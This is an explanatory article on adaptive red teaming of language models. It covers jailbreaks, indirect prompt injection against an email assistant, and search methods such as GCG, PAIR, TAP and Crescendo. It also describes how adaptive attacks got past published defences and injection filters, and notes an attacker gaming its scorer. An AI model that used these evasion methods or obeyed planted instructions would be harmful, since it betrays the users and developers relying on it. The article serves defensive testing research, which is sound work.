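# Adaptive red teaming and prompt-injection testing of aligned language models

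## What are jailbreaks, prompt injections and automated red teaming?

Red teaming is attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before a hostile outsider does. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it means sending a model inputs chosen to make it misbehave and counting how often it does. At first, people did this by hand. In automated red teaming, a program (often a second language model) writes the inputs and another program usually judges the replies, so a single test can include hundreds of thousands of attempts.

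Most of these tests look for one of two failures. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into the text a model reads so that the model stops following the people it should.

### What an aligned model refuses

In this field, an aligned model is one whose developer has trained it to be helpful and to refuse some requests. This training comes after the model has learned to predict text. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and the developer rewards the model for the kind they prefer. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out.

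Developers publish some of the kinds of requests they want their models to refuse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, rules out help with biological or nuclear weapons, terrorism, child abuse and mass surveillance, among other things. No user or business customer can lift those rules. The document has only a few such rules and a larger set of defaults, which users can change. A model should refuse to help a user get a bomb but should generally agree to write a few insults about a user who asks for them, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains.

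The company also concedes there that its released models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. Refusal is a learned tendency, and red teamers search for inputs that the model should refuse but doesn't.

### Three attacks on one email assistant

Suppose a software firm builds an email assistant on another company's language model. The firm gives the assistant standing instructions to handle the user's mail and keep these instructions private. A user asks the assistant to answer the emails that arrived overnight. One of them includes a passage in which a stranger asks the assistant for the user's bank statements. The stranger needs only the user's email address to send this, not an account or password. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) uses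 a very similar example.

The same assistant is open to attack from its own user, and the differences matter for what a test should count.

| Attack | Who attacks | Who stands to be harmed | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Usually people outside the conversation, such as the recipients of a scam | The model writes something its developer trained it to refuse |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The firm that built the application | The assistant abandons the firm's instructions, for example by revealing them |
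| Indirect prompt injection | A third party, through an email, web page or file | The user | The assistant does what the planted text calls for, such as sending the bank statements |

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that prompt injections target the application built around a model, whereas jailbreaks target the model's own safety behaviour. A jailbreak often doesn't contradict anything earlier in the conversation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) associate jailbreaks with content that is dangerous to the public, and injections with harm to particular users, such as leaked data, deleted files and unauthorised emails.

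Definitions of "prompt injection" vary. OpenAI's explainer uses the term only for attacks by a third party, while Wallace and colleagues also include attacks by the user. Jailbreaks and prompt injections can also overlap. If the firm's standing instructions contain a safety rule and the user talks the assistant out of it, the attack is arguably both a jailbreak and a direct injection. Readers can therefore learn little from a published "injection rate" unless they know who carried out the attacks.

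David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why a language model might obey instructions in a stranger's email. It compares the problem with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database has separate channels for commands and data. A language model has only one stream of text, and it predicts what comes next regardless of who wrote each part. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely prevented, and advises designers to limit what an assistant can do if an injection succeeds.

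### The instruction hierarchy

Developers have tried to use training to create the boundary that the technology lacks. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI attributed the attacks to models giving all text the same priority, which they compared to an operating system running a stranger's code with full privileges. Their remedy was to rank text by its source, with messages from the application's developer first, the user's messages next, and the output of tools, such as web pages and emails, last.

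OpenAI has since separated its own instructions from those of developers who build on its models. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) now ranks instructions, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user and tool, with the system level reserved for OpenAI. In one example, the developer tells a maths tutor model to help without giving the answer away, and the user asks for just the answer. The model should follow the developer and start working through the problem instead.

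Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule in terms of sets. Let B₀ be all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that would satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the top. Then, for each role in turn:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if that intersection contains anything; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

The tutor's developer allows only replies that withhold the answer. No reply can do that and also give the user the answer they demand, so the model should disregard the demand. If the user had asked for help in Spanish, many replies would have satisfied everyone, and the model should have switched to Spanish.

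Taken literally, the rule leaves a gap in the email assistant's case. A user who asks for replies to the morning's mail has not forbidden the assistant to send bank statements, so the stranger's instruction doesn't contradict any higher-ranked one. The *Model Spec* closes this gap by giving tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default, so the assistant should ignore instructions in them unless someone higher up has delegated that authority. Wallace and colleagues similarly treated every instruction found on a web page as unwanted during training. They were wary of extending this to higher-ranked sources, because a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would resist injection very well but be close to useless.

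They tried the idea on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, even though they had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. The model also began to refuse or ignore some harmless requests. A model still has to learn the ranking, just as it learns to refuse, so red teams should test it too.

### Attacker, target, judge and success rate

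The target is the model or agent under test. An agent is a model that can use tools such as a browser or a mailbox. The attacker writes the attacks and can be a person, a search program, or a language model, which is then called the attacker model. The judge decides whether each attack worked. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) surveys the kinds of judge in use, including keyword lists, trained classifiers, language models and human readers. In many automated systems, the attacker receives the judge's verdict, alters the attack and tries again.

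For the email assistant, the judge can be a few lines of code that check whether the assistant sent a message to the stranger. A jailbreak is harder to score because a person or a model has to read the reply and decide whether it really contains the forbidden content, and both make mistakes.

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Mazeika and colleagues write it as

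ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where x₁ to x_N are the test inputs, f(xᵢ) is the target's reply to one of them, y is the behaviour the attacker is after, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The same test can give different attack success rates (ASRs), depending on whether they are calculated per attempt or per scenario. Say a tester prepares 20 scenarios for the email assistant and makes 10 attempts at each, and 12 of the 200 attempts succeed. The ASR per attempt is 12/200, or 6%. But if those 12 successes fall in 5 different scenarios, the ASR per scenario is 5/20, or 25%.

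News reports often mix the two conventions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, about a 2026 Anthropic model, gives a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios and then a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a different company's test. The 15 attempts are the query budget, the number of times an attacker may try the target, and a rate quoted without a query budget is hard to compare with other rates.

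### What the attacker can see

Attackers also differ in how much of the target is open to them. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels.

An attacker with full access, often called white-box access, has the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set during training) and can observe its internal states. The attacker can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, and use them to guide a search for effective attacks. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone has it to models with public parameters.

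At the middle level, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, but the outputs include the probability the model assigned to each possible next word or piece of a word. So even when an attempt fails, the attacker can see whether the last change made a refusal slightly less probable.

With text-only access, the attacker sees only the finished reply, as an ordinary chatbot user does. The stranger who writes to the email assistant may see less, perhaps only whether an answer arrives.

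Full access to a model has so far helped attackers less than one might expect. GCG, a well-known gradient-guided method from 2023, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or about a quarter of a million queries, to tune a string of 20 word-pieces. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable on language models and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text.

### From human testers to shared test sets

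Early red teams wrote their attacks by hand. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) released 38,961 of these attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They compared models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters, and found that larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained on human feedback. The other types of model they tested showed no such trend.

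Handwritten attacks are slow and costly, and testers overlook things. A standard cautionary tale is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that hostile users provoked into posting racist messages in 2016, after the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but not that one. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, most of them at DeepMind, cited the case when they set one model to test another. Their procedure had three stages:

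1. An attacker model writes test questions.
2. The target, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, answers them.
3. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive language, picks out the offensive answers.

In the simplest version, the attacker model continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It generated half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Only 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% in a set written by paid human testers, so the two approaches seemed to find different failures. Perez and colleagues presented their method as a complement to human testing, and noted that the classifier used to detect offensive replies could be biased or wrong.

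Other automated methods followed quickly, but nobody could say which worked best. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine incompatible ways of scoring them, and found that changing only the maximum length of the target's reply moved some success rates by up to 30%. They built HarmBench so that methods could be compared on the same test. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, in seven categories that include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. The team wrote the behaviours by hand after summarising the usage policies of four AI companies. They set aside 410 for a final test, which nobody was supposed to use for tuning an attack or a defence.

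Their first comparison covered 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. No attack worked well against all the models and defences, and every defence failed against at least one attack. Robustness did not depend on model size, which appears to conflict with Anthropic's earlier result, though Anthropic compared models from a single developer.

HarmBench tests what a model will write. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a counterpart for what an agent will do. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has ordinary user tasks and a few attacker goals, and every task in a setting meets every goal there:

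| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Program code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards to see what changed. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a good injection might hijack it too. They also recorded whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that does nothing would resist every attack. In 2024, the models they tested solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases.

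AgentDojo is still in use. By mid-2026 it had over 900 pairs of tasks and goals, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *StepGuard* (2026) tests a filter on agents' actions in both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer environment with longer and more open-ended tasks.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test uses attacks fixed in advance and gives every target the same ones. This makes results comparable and the test easy to repeat. But a developer can, knowingly or not, build a defence that stops those attacks and little else, which Debenedetti and colleagues call extremely easy to do. They therefore intended AgentDojo as a framework to which researchers would add new attacks, though it also came with ready-made ones.

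An adaptive attack is tailored to its target. The attacker may revise it based on the target's replies, or design it from the start with knowledge of the defence. A static test of the email assistant would send the same hundred messages to every version, whereas an adaptive attacker would send one message, look at what the assistant did, and rewrite the message. Nasr and colleagues argue that only adaptive attacks can show that a defence is robust.

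The 2022 DeepMind experiment already compared static and adaptive attacks. The half-million questions were static because the attacker wrote them without seeing the chatbot's answers. In another version, Perez and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the classifier labeled the chatbot's reply as offensive. The share of offensive replies rose from 3.7% to over 40% with the same chatbot and classifier. The attacker's questions also became repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible". When the researchers kept the attacker closer to its original writing style, it was less successful but more varied, and its questions were about as difficult and diverse as those of the paid human testers.

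## How does a test revise its attack after a refusal?

In 2022, Perez and colleagues trained an attacker that learned from its rewards but never revised a failed question. Most adaptive tests since then stay with one scenario for longer and use the target model's last reply to write each new attack.

Nasr and colleagues found that most of these tests use the same four-step loop, whether the attacker is a gradient method, a search program, a trained model or a person. They call the steps propose, score, select and update (PSSU).

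1. Propose: the attacker takes the goal, along with whatever it has kept from earlier rounds, and produces one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score: the testing program gives each candidate to the target, collects the reply and attaches a score to it, sometimes with written comments.
3. Select: the program compares the scored candidates and keeps the promising ones.
4. Update: the program changes the starting point for the next proposal. Depending on the method, this can be the text of the attack, a log of the conversation, a pool of past attempts or the attacker's own parameters.

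The fourth step makes the test adaptive. Without it, the program would send a batch of attacks and rank them, but the results would not affect the next batch.

### A toy run

In the earlier email assistant example, a tester plays the stranger and wants the assistant to forward a dummy file to an outside address. The program starts with three candidate emails, keeps the best two after each round and writes two revisions of each. A judge scores the assistant's behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 means the file arrived. The run below is invented.

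| Round | Candidate | Revised from | What the assistant did | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | Summarised the email, ignoring the request | 1 | Drop |
| 1 | B | – | Refused and warned the user | 2 | Keep |
| 1 | C | – | Asked the user whether to forward the file | 5 | Keep |
| 2 | B1 | B | Refused again | 2 | Drop |
| 2 | B2 | B | Nothing: the program rejected the email for requesting the wrong file | – | Reject |
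| 2 | C1 | C | Prepared the message but did not send it | 7 | Keep |
| 2 | C2 | C | Asked the user again | 5 | Keep |
| 3 | C1a | C1 | Forwarded the file | 10 | Stop |

The run used seven queries because B2 never reached the assistant. One of the seven attempts succeeded, so the success rate per attempt is 14%, but the scenario as a whole counts as a success.

### What the attacker learns from a refusal

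A and B both failed, but B's failure is more useful to the attacker. B's refusal shows that the assistant noticed the request and recognised that it should not obey, while A's reply doesn't show whether the assistant noticed the request at all. A refusal may also include a reason or a partial answer, either of which the attacker can use to revise the attack.

If the judge had returned only "failed", A, B and C would have tied. The program would have had to keep two at random, and a third of the time it would have discarded C, which later led to the attack that worked. Nasr and colleagues write that, in their own search program, an attacker given only a yes or no cannot measure progress, and the search becomes essentially random. They therefore passed the target's output back to the attacker and had a separate critic model score it from 1 to 10.

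An earlier experiment by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) complicates this. In *Tree of Attacks*, they built a search program called TAP whose judge also scored replies from 1 to 10. When they replaced those scores with a plain yes or no, the share of harmful requests for which TAP found a jailbreak against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo went from 84% to 86%, a difference of one request out of 50. The number of queries barely changed.

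The two findings are probably compatible. TAP's attacker model could still read the target's earlier replies, even when the score showed only that an attempt had failed. The text of a refusal can give a language model much of the information that a finer score would. The score matters more to the part of the program that ranks candidates without reading them, and Mehrotra and colleagues' result suggests that TAP could work without a good ranking at that stage.

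### The methods of 2023 and 2024

One of the best-known early methods makes no use of the wording of a refusal. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It leaves the forbidden request as it is and adds a suffix, the only part the program may change. The program looks for a suffix that makes the target likely to open its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun to agree usually carries on. The score is a loss:

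L(x) = −log p(y | x),

where x is the whole input, suffix included, and y is the opening the attacker wants. The loss falls as that opening becomes more probable, so the program can measure progress even while every actual reply would be a refusal.

At each step, the program uses gradients to find promising swaps of single word-pieces. It draws a random batch of these swaps, calculates the exact loss for each and keeps the best one. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked in almost the same way but chose the position to change in advance, whereas GCG can change any position in the suffix. With this change, GCG got Vicuna, an open model, to reproduce a chosen harmful string in 88% of cases, against 25% for AutoPrompt.

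GCG needs the target's parameters and about 256,000 queries for a single request. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports that it takes 1.8 hours on a data-centre chip. The paper's method, PAIR, found a jailbreak for the same model in 34 seconds on average, for about three cents.

PAIR saves queries by having a language model read the replies. The attacker model writes a complete message, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the program adds the message, the answer and the verdict to the attacker's chat history and asks for another try. The attacker must first write down a possible reason for the failure. When the researchers dropped that instruction, the success rate on Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%. The target receives each new message with no record of the earlier attempts.

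Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations side by side, each with at most three tries, for a maximum of 90 queries. In their main test of 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% with Vicuna, 48% with GPT-4 and none with Claude 2.

TAP builds on PAIR by letting the conversation branch. In each round, the attacker model writes four revisions of every attempt still in play. An evaluator model removes those that no longer ask for the original information, the target answers the rest, and the program keeps the ten highest-scoring attempts. It repeats this for up to ten rounds. Mehrotra and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target:

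| Version | Requests jailbroken | Mean queries per request |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without the off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching, repeated 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | 44% | 47.1 |

The off-topic check saved queries, as intended, and also improved the success rate. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that off-topic attempts can fill all ten places and push out the ones still relevant to the goal. Branching helped more, presumably because it allows the search to drop a poor idea for a better one, where a single chain would keep revising it.

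An attack found by one of these searches can also be tried on other models, but it is then static. Zou and colleagues tuned suffixes on open models and reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With suffixes tuned on Vicuna, Chao and colleagues later got 57% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4, and Mehrotra and colleagues got 4 successes out of 50 on GPT-3.5 and none on GPT-4. The requests and judges differed, so these results don't cleanly measure a decline. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that developers had updated their models against GCG. They also think that readable attacks transfer better than meaningless strings, and TAP's and PAIR's attacks did transfer more often than GCG's.

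GCG, PAIR and TAP all search for a single message that works by itself. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, instead treated the whole conversation as the attack. Their method, Crescendo, opens with an innocuous question and moves towards the forbidden content in small steps, each referring to the target's previous answer. They measured the effect on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with a three-question conversation about swearing. The model's probability of complying with the second question was 36.2% when it was asked alone and 99.99% when it followed the first.

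A refusal is a problem in Crescendo because it becomes part of the conversation that the target reads next. The automated version therefore has a separate judge that looks only for refusals and blocked replies. When it finds one, the program deletes the question from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's, marked as refused. The program allows ten rounds and up to ten of these deletions, and the researchers usually ran it ten times per task.

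Over ten runs per task, Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4 an average of 56.2% of the time. It succeeded at least once on 49 of the 50 tasks (98%).

Testers still use Crescendo, through Microsoft's testing tool PyRIT. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes 20 automated runs for each model and goal, with the same limits of ten turns and ten retractions. The judge models did not always apply the researchers' definition of success, so they carried out the attacks by hand for the conversations they wanted to study closely.

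### Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning

The evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues built in 2025 keeps a much larger memory than PAIR or TAP. It stores past attacks in a grid whose cells stand for different lengths and degrees of diversity, with room for only the best attack in each cell. A short, unusual attack therefore doesn't have to compete with a long, conventional one. In each round, the program draws some attacks from the store, partly at random, and gives them to a language model together with their scores and the target's replies. The model writes eight new versions. (The grid comes from an existing algorithm called MAP-Elites. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the exact choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much.)

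The search could use up to 800 queries on each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, but most runs needed far fewer. With no added defence, it succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, with a median of 13 queries. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios, with a median of 58. The GPT-5 Mini median leaves out the failed runs, so it understates how many queries the search typically used on that model.

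The reinforcement-learning attacker revises on two timescales. Within a session, it makes five attempts, using the reply and score from each to revise the next. It runs 32 sessions on each example. A training algorithm then adjusts the attacker's parameters to favour whatever did best, so later sessions can benefit from earlier ones even though the attacker no longer has their text. Against some defences, the scores rose gradually. Against one, the attacker did badly at first, found a few attacks that partly worked, and then improved very suddenly, so a tester who stopped early would have overestimated that defence.

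| Method | What changes between tries | Feedback | Published budget for one goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | One word-piece of a suffix | Gradients and exact probabilities | 256,000 queries |
| PAIR | The whole message | The reply and a verdict | At most 90 queries |
| TAP | Several versions of the message, in branches | The reply and a score | Ten rounds; 22.5 queries on average against GPT-4 Turbo |
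| Crescendo | The next turn of a conversation | The reply, a refusal check and a score | Ten runs of ten rounds |
| Evolutionary search | A stored population of attacks | The target's output and a critic's score | At most 800 queries |
| Reinforcement learning | The message, then the attacker's parameters | The reply and a score | 32 sessions of five tries |

Reported success rates for the same method can differ between studies. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR succeeds against GPT-4 48% of the time, while Mehrotra and colleagues report 60%. Russinovich and colleagues report 40% averaged over ten runs, or 76% if one success in ten is enough. Each team used a different attacker model. Mehrotra and colleagues and Russinovich and colleagues used the same 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Chao and colleagues used other requests, a different judge and a later version of GPT-4 than Mehrotra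 and colleagues.

### Many fresh tries or one long revision?

A tester with 90 queries to spend can make 90 unrelated attempts or revise one attempt 89 times. Unrelated attempts do better than one might expect. If each has a probability p of succeeding in a given scenario, the probability that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p at 2% and N at 50, that is already 64%. So when a revised attack gets through on the fiftieth try, the revision may have had nothing to do with it. For a sequence of revisions the formula becomes

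1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N),

where each probability depends on what the attacker took from the tries before it. Revising pays if the later probabilities go up. They can also go down, if the attacker gets attached to an idea that doesn't work.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*. GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI trained by playing it against its targets, but for this comparison they used an attacker without that training. It was an internal helpful-only model, which follows instructions and has not had the usual refusal training. The target was a GPT-5 series model. In each test case, a high-priority message gave the target a rule, and the attacker had to fill in a lower-priority message that would make the target break it.

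In the first condition, every attempt was independent. In the second, the attacker could call the target as a tool, see the result and edit its attack before calling again. The researchers measured the share of test cases with at least one success and plotted it against the number of calls. The share rose with more calls in both conditions. At the same number of calls, the attacker that saw earlier results succeeded in more cases, and its advantage grew as the number of calls increased.

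The comparison holds the number of queries equal, but probably not the attacker's compute, because a model that revises has to process a growing record of its failed attempts. If a tester's main expense is running the attacker, the advantage of revising could be smaller at equal cost than at equal queries.

Chao and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2023. When they let PAIR's conversations run longer, most successes came on the first or second try, and later tries added little. Beyond 50 tries, performance got worse because the attacker model had fallen into a loop, so they chose 30 short conversations instead of a few long ones. The evolutionary search falls somewhere in between. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that running more of it in parallel would have helped.

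The most likely explanation is that attacker models have become better at learning from a long record. PAIR's attacker was Mixtral, an open model from 2023, whereas OpenAI's could write files, run code and test several variants of an attack within one attempt. But the tasks also differed, and trying to break a precise rule, such as a ban on a certain word, may give an attacker clearer feedback than a refused request for dangerous information. None of these papers repeats the 2023 experiment with a 2026 attacker, so their results can't separate the two explanations. TAP's results suggest that a test need not rely on only one approach, since its mixture of revision and branching beat 40 separate chains of revision with fewer queries.

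### Stopping, memory and permitted edits

PAIR and TAP stop as soon as the judge labels a response a success. This saves money, but it makes the success rate per attempt hard to interpret, because a run can contain at most one success however weak the target is. It also means that a judge's mistake can end a run before the attack has worked. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced TAP's GPT-4 judge with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as measured afterwards by GPT-4, fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker judge kept labeling failed attacks as successes, so the search stopped after an average of 4.4 queries.

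OpenAI's training procedure for GPT-Red separates searching from scoring. The attacker may query the target during its search, but the program discards those results. The attacker then submits one final attack, and the program runs the target again with it. A success during the search therefore counts only if the attack works again. The resulting success rate reflects how reliable the attacker's best attack is more than whether the target ever failed.

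An attacker can also carry lessons from one scenario to the next. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the attacker did this across ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent, and chose when to attack each one. This is closer to how a person would work than starting afresh in each scenario. But a success in the eighth scenario may then depend on something the attacker found in the third, so the ten results can't be treated as independent measurements.

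A test's realism also depends on whether the attacker could erase a refusal from the target's memory. Crescendo's retractions are realistic for a chatbot that lets users edit their messages, but less realistic for the email assistant, since a stranger can't remove a suspicious email from the user's inbox after the assistant has flagged it. A test that lets the attacker wipe the record after each refusal measures the risk from someone who can also do so in practice.

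A test should let the attacker edit only what a real attacker could control. A stranger can write an email but can't rewrite the assistant's standing instructions or change how its search tool works. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red change only a single tool result or a small set of unprivileged files, with its attack placed at a position fixed in advance. When the attack was an image that replaced part of a document, the new image had to preserve the facts the target needed for the user's task, so that the attacker couldn't "win" by making the task impossible.

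### Checking that an attack is valid

An attacker that earns points for successes will also find unintended ways to earn them. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they tested a defence by trying to make the target produce a particular phrase. The attacker could choose the phrase, and it learned to repeat a string many times because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised the score but was little evidence of how well the defence worked. The researchers checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited the scoring.

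GPT-Red's training was too large for that, so its checks are mostly automatic. Programs and language models reject an attack that breaks the rules of the scenario, for example by being too long or lacking the format of a real tool result. An invalid attack gets a reward of zero. Wallace and colleagues added two filters for jailbreaks. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, since the user would learn nothing new from the answer. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. TAP's off-topic check is similar, because a target that answers a different, harmless question hasn't failed.

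Some doubtful successes get past such checks. In one example from the GPT-Red paper, the target had instructions not to use emoji, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the checking code treated a Chinese reply as a violation. Most people would probably call that a badly written rule, not a successful attack. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit such ambiguities.

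Stricter checks would remove some of these cases, but they could also make the target look safer than it is. The test for plausible conversations, for instance, depends on a judgement about how users behave, and people who attack chatbots don't always write like ordinary users. The filter could therefore throw out strange attacks that would have worked.

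## How much do results change when the attack adapts to the defence?

A defence that looks nearly perfect in a static test can fail almost completely in an adaptive one.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. For each defence, they used the methods they thought most likely to work, chiefly their evolutionary search and their reinforcement-learning attacker. They also gave the reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

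### Twelve defences in four classes

Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for example with special delimiters, so the model can tell where it came from. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO, which is meant for jailbreaks, adds a protective instruction found by automatic search. With AgentDojo's static attacks, success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were as low as 1%. The evolutionary search raised both to over 95%, and the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against RPO 98% of the time. Prompts like these can remind the model which task is the user's, but the model still has to work out what that task requires, and it can mistake an injection for one of the required steps.

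Circuit Breakers, which defends against jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which defend against prompt injections, instead train the model further on examples of attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, while the evolutionary search reached 96%. The training examples came from a limited set of attack methods, and the models learned to resist little else. Nasr and colleagues point out that the same thing happened in image recognition, where training produced real robustness only when it included a search for new attacks, and then only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

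Filters are separate classifiers that read a model's inputs or outputs and block anything that looks like an attack. The search succeeded over 90% of the time against three of them (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. A filter is a neural network that misses some attacks, so an attacker can look for text that gets past it and still works on the model behind it. Many of the successful injections did not look harmful, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text. The attacker had an unusual advantage because it received the filter's confidence score after each try.

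The last two defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has presumably overridden that instruction. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. A tool call that appears in both runs can't have come from the user's request, so MELON attributes it to the text. Both defences detect an injection by a side effect, so they miss injections that don't produce it. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker got the model to do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

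The MELON results also show how much the attacker gained from knowing the defence's design. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, a static attack succeeded in 23% of scenarios. A search that used no knowledge of MELON succeeded in 76%, because it happened to find injections that took effect in only one of the two runs. When the search used full knowledge of the method, it succeeded in 95%.

### Static and adaptive results side by side

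Seven of the defences can be added to any model, and Nasr and colleagues tested them with several. The table gives success rates per scenario on AgentDojo for one standard static attack and for the evolutionary search. The last column gives the share of ordinary user tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence in place.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
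|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer who used it to test a new filter on that model would have seen a perfect score and might have credited the filter. The 1% for Spotlighting has a similar explanation, because it was measured on MetaSecAlign, a model that already had its own protection. When Spotlighting was combined with Gemini, the static attack still worked 28% of the time.

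These figures can't be used to rank the defences, and Nasr and colleagues say that was not their aim. Across the full set of 12, the tests used different benchmarks, attacks and definitions of success. For example, StruQ failed if the model produced a chosen phrase, while MELON failed if the agent carried out the attacker's task. The order of the seven defences in the table also depends on the model. Spotlighting has the worst adaptive result on Gemini and the best on GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard does well on both, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard's small advantage would survive if it were tuned to block legitimate text less often.

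They also conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results better than the drop from 75% to 47% when GPT-5 Mini used Spotlighting. The search's results vary a lot between runs, and each scenario had only one, so Spotlighting's true effect may be smaller. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

### Is it adaptation, or just more tries?

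A static attack is tried once, while the search could make up to 800 attempts. Some of the gap could therefore come from the number of attempts, or from using an optimised attack instead of a handwritten one. Two other studies included comparisons that help to separate these effects.

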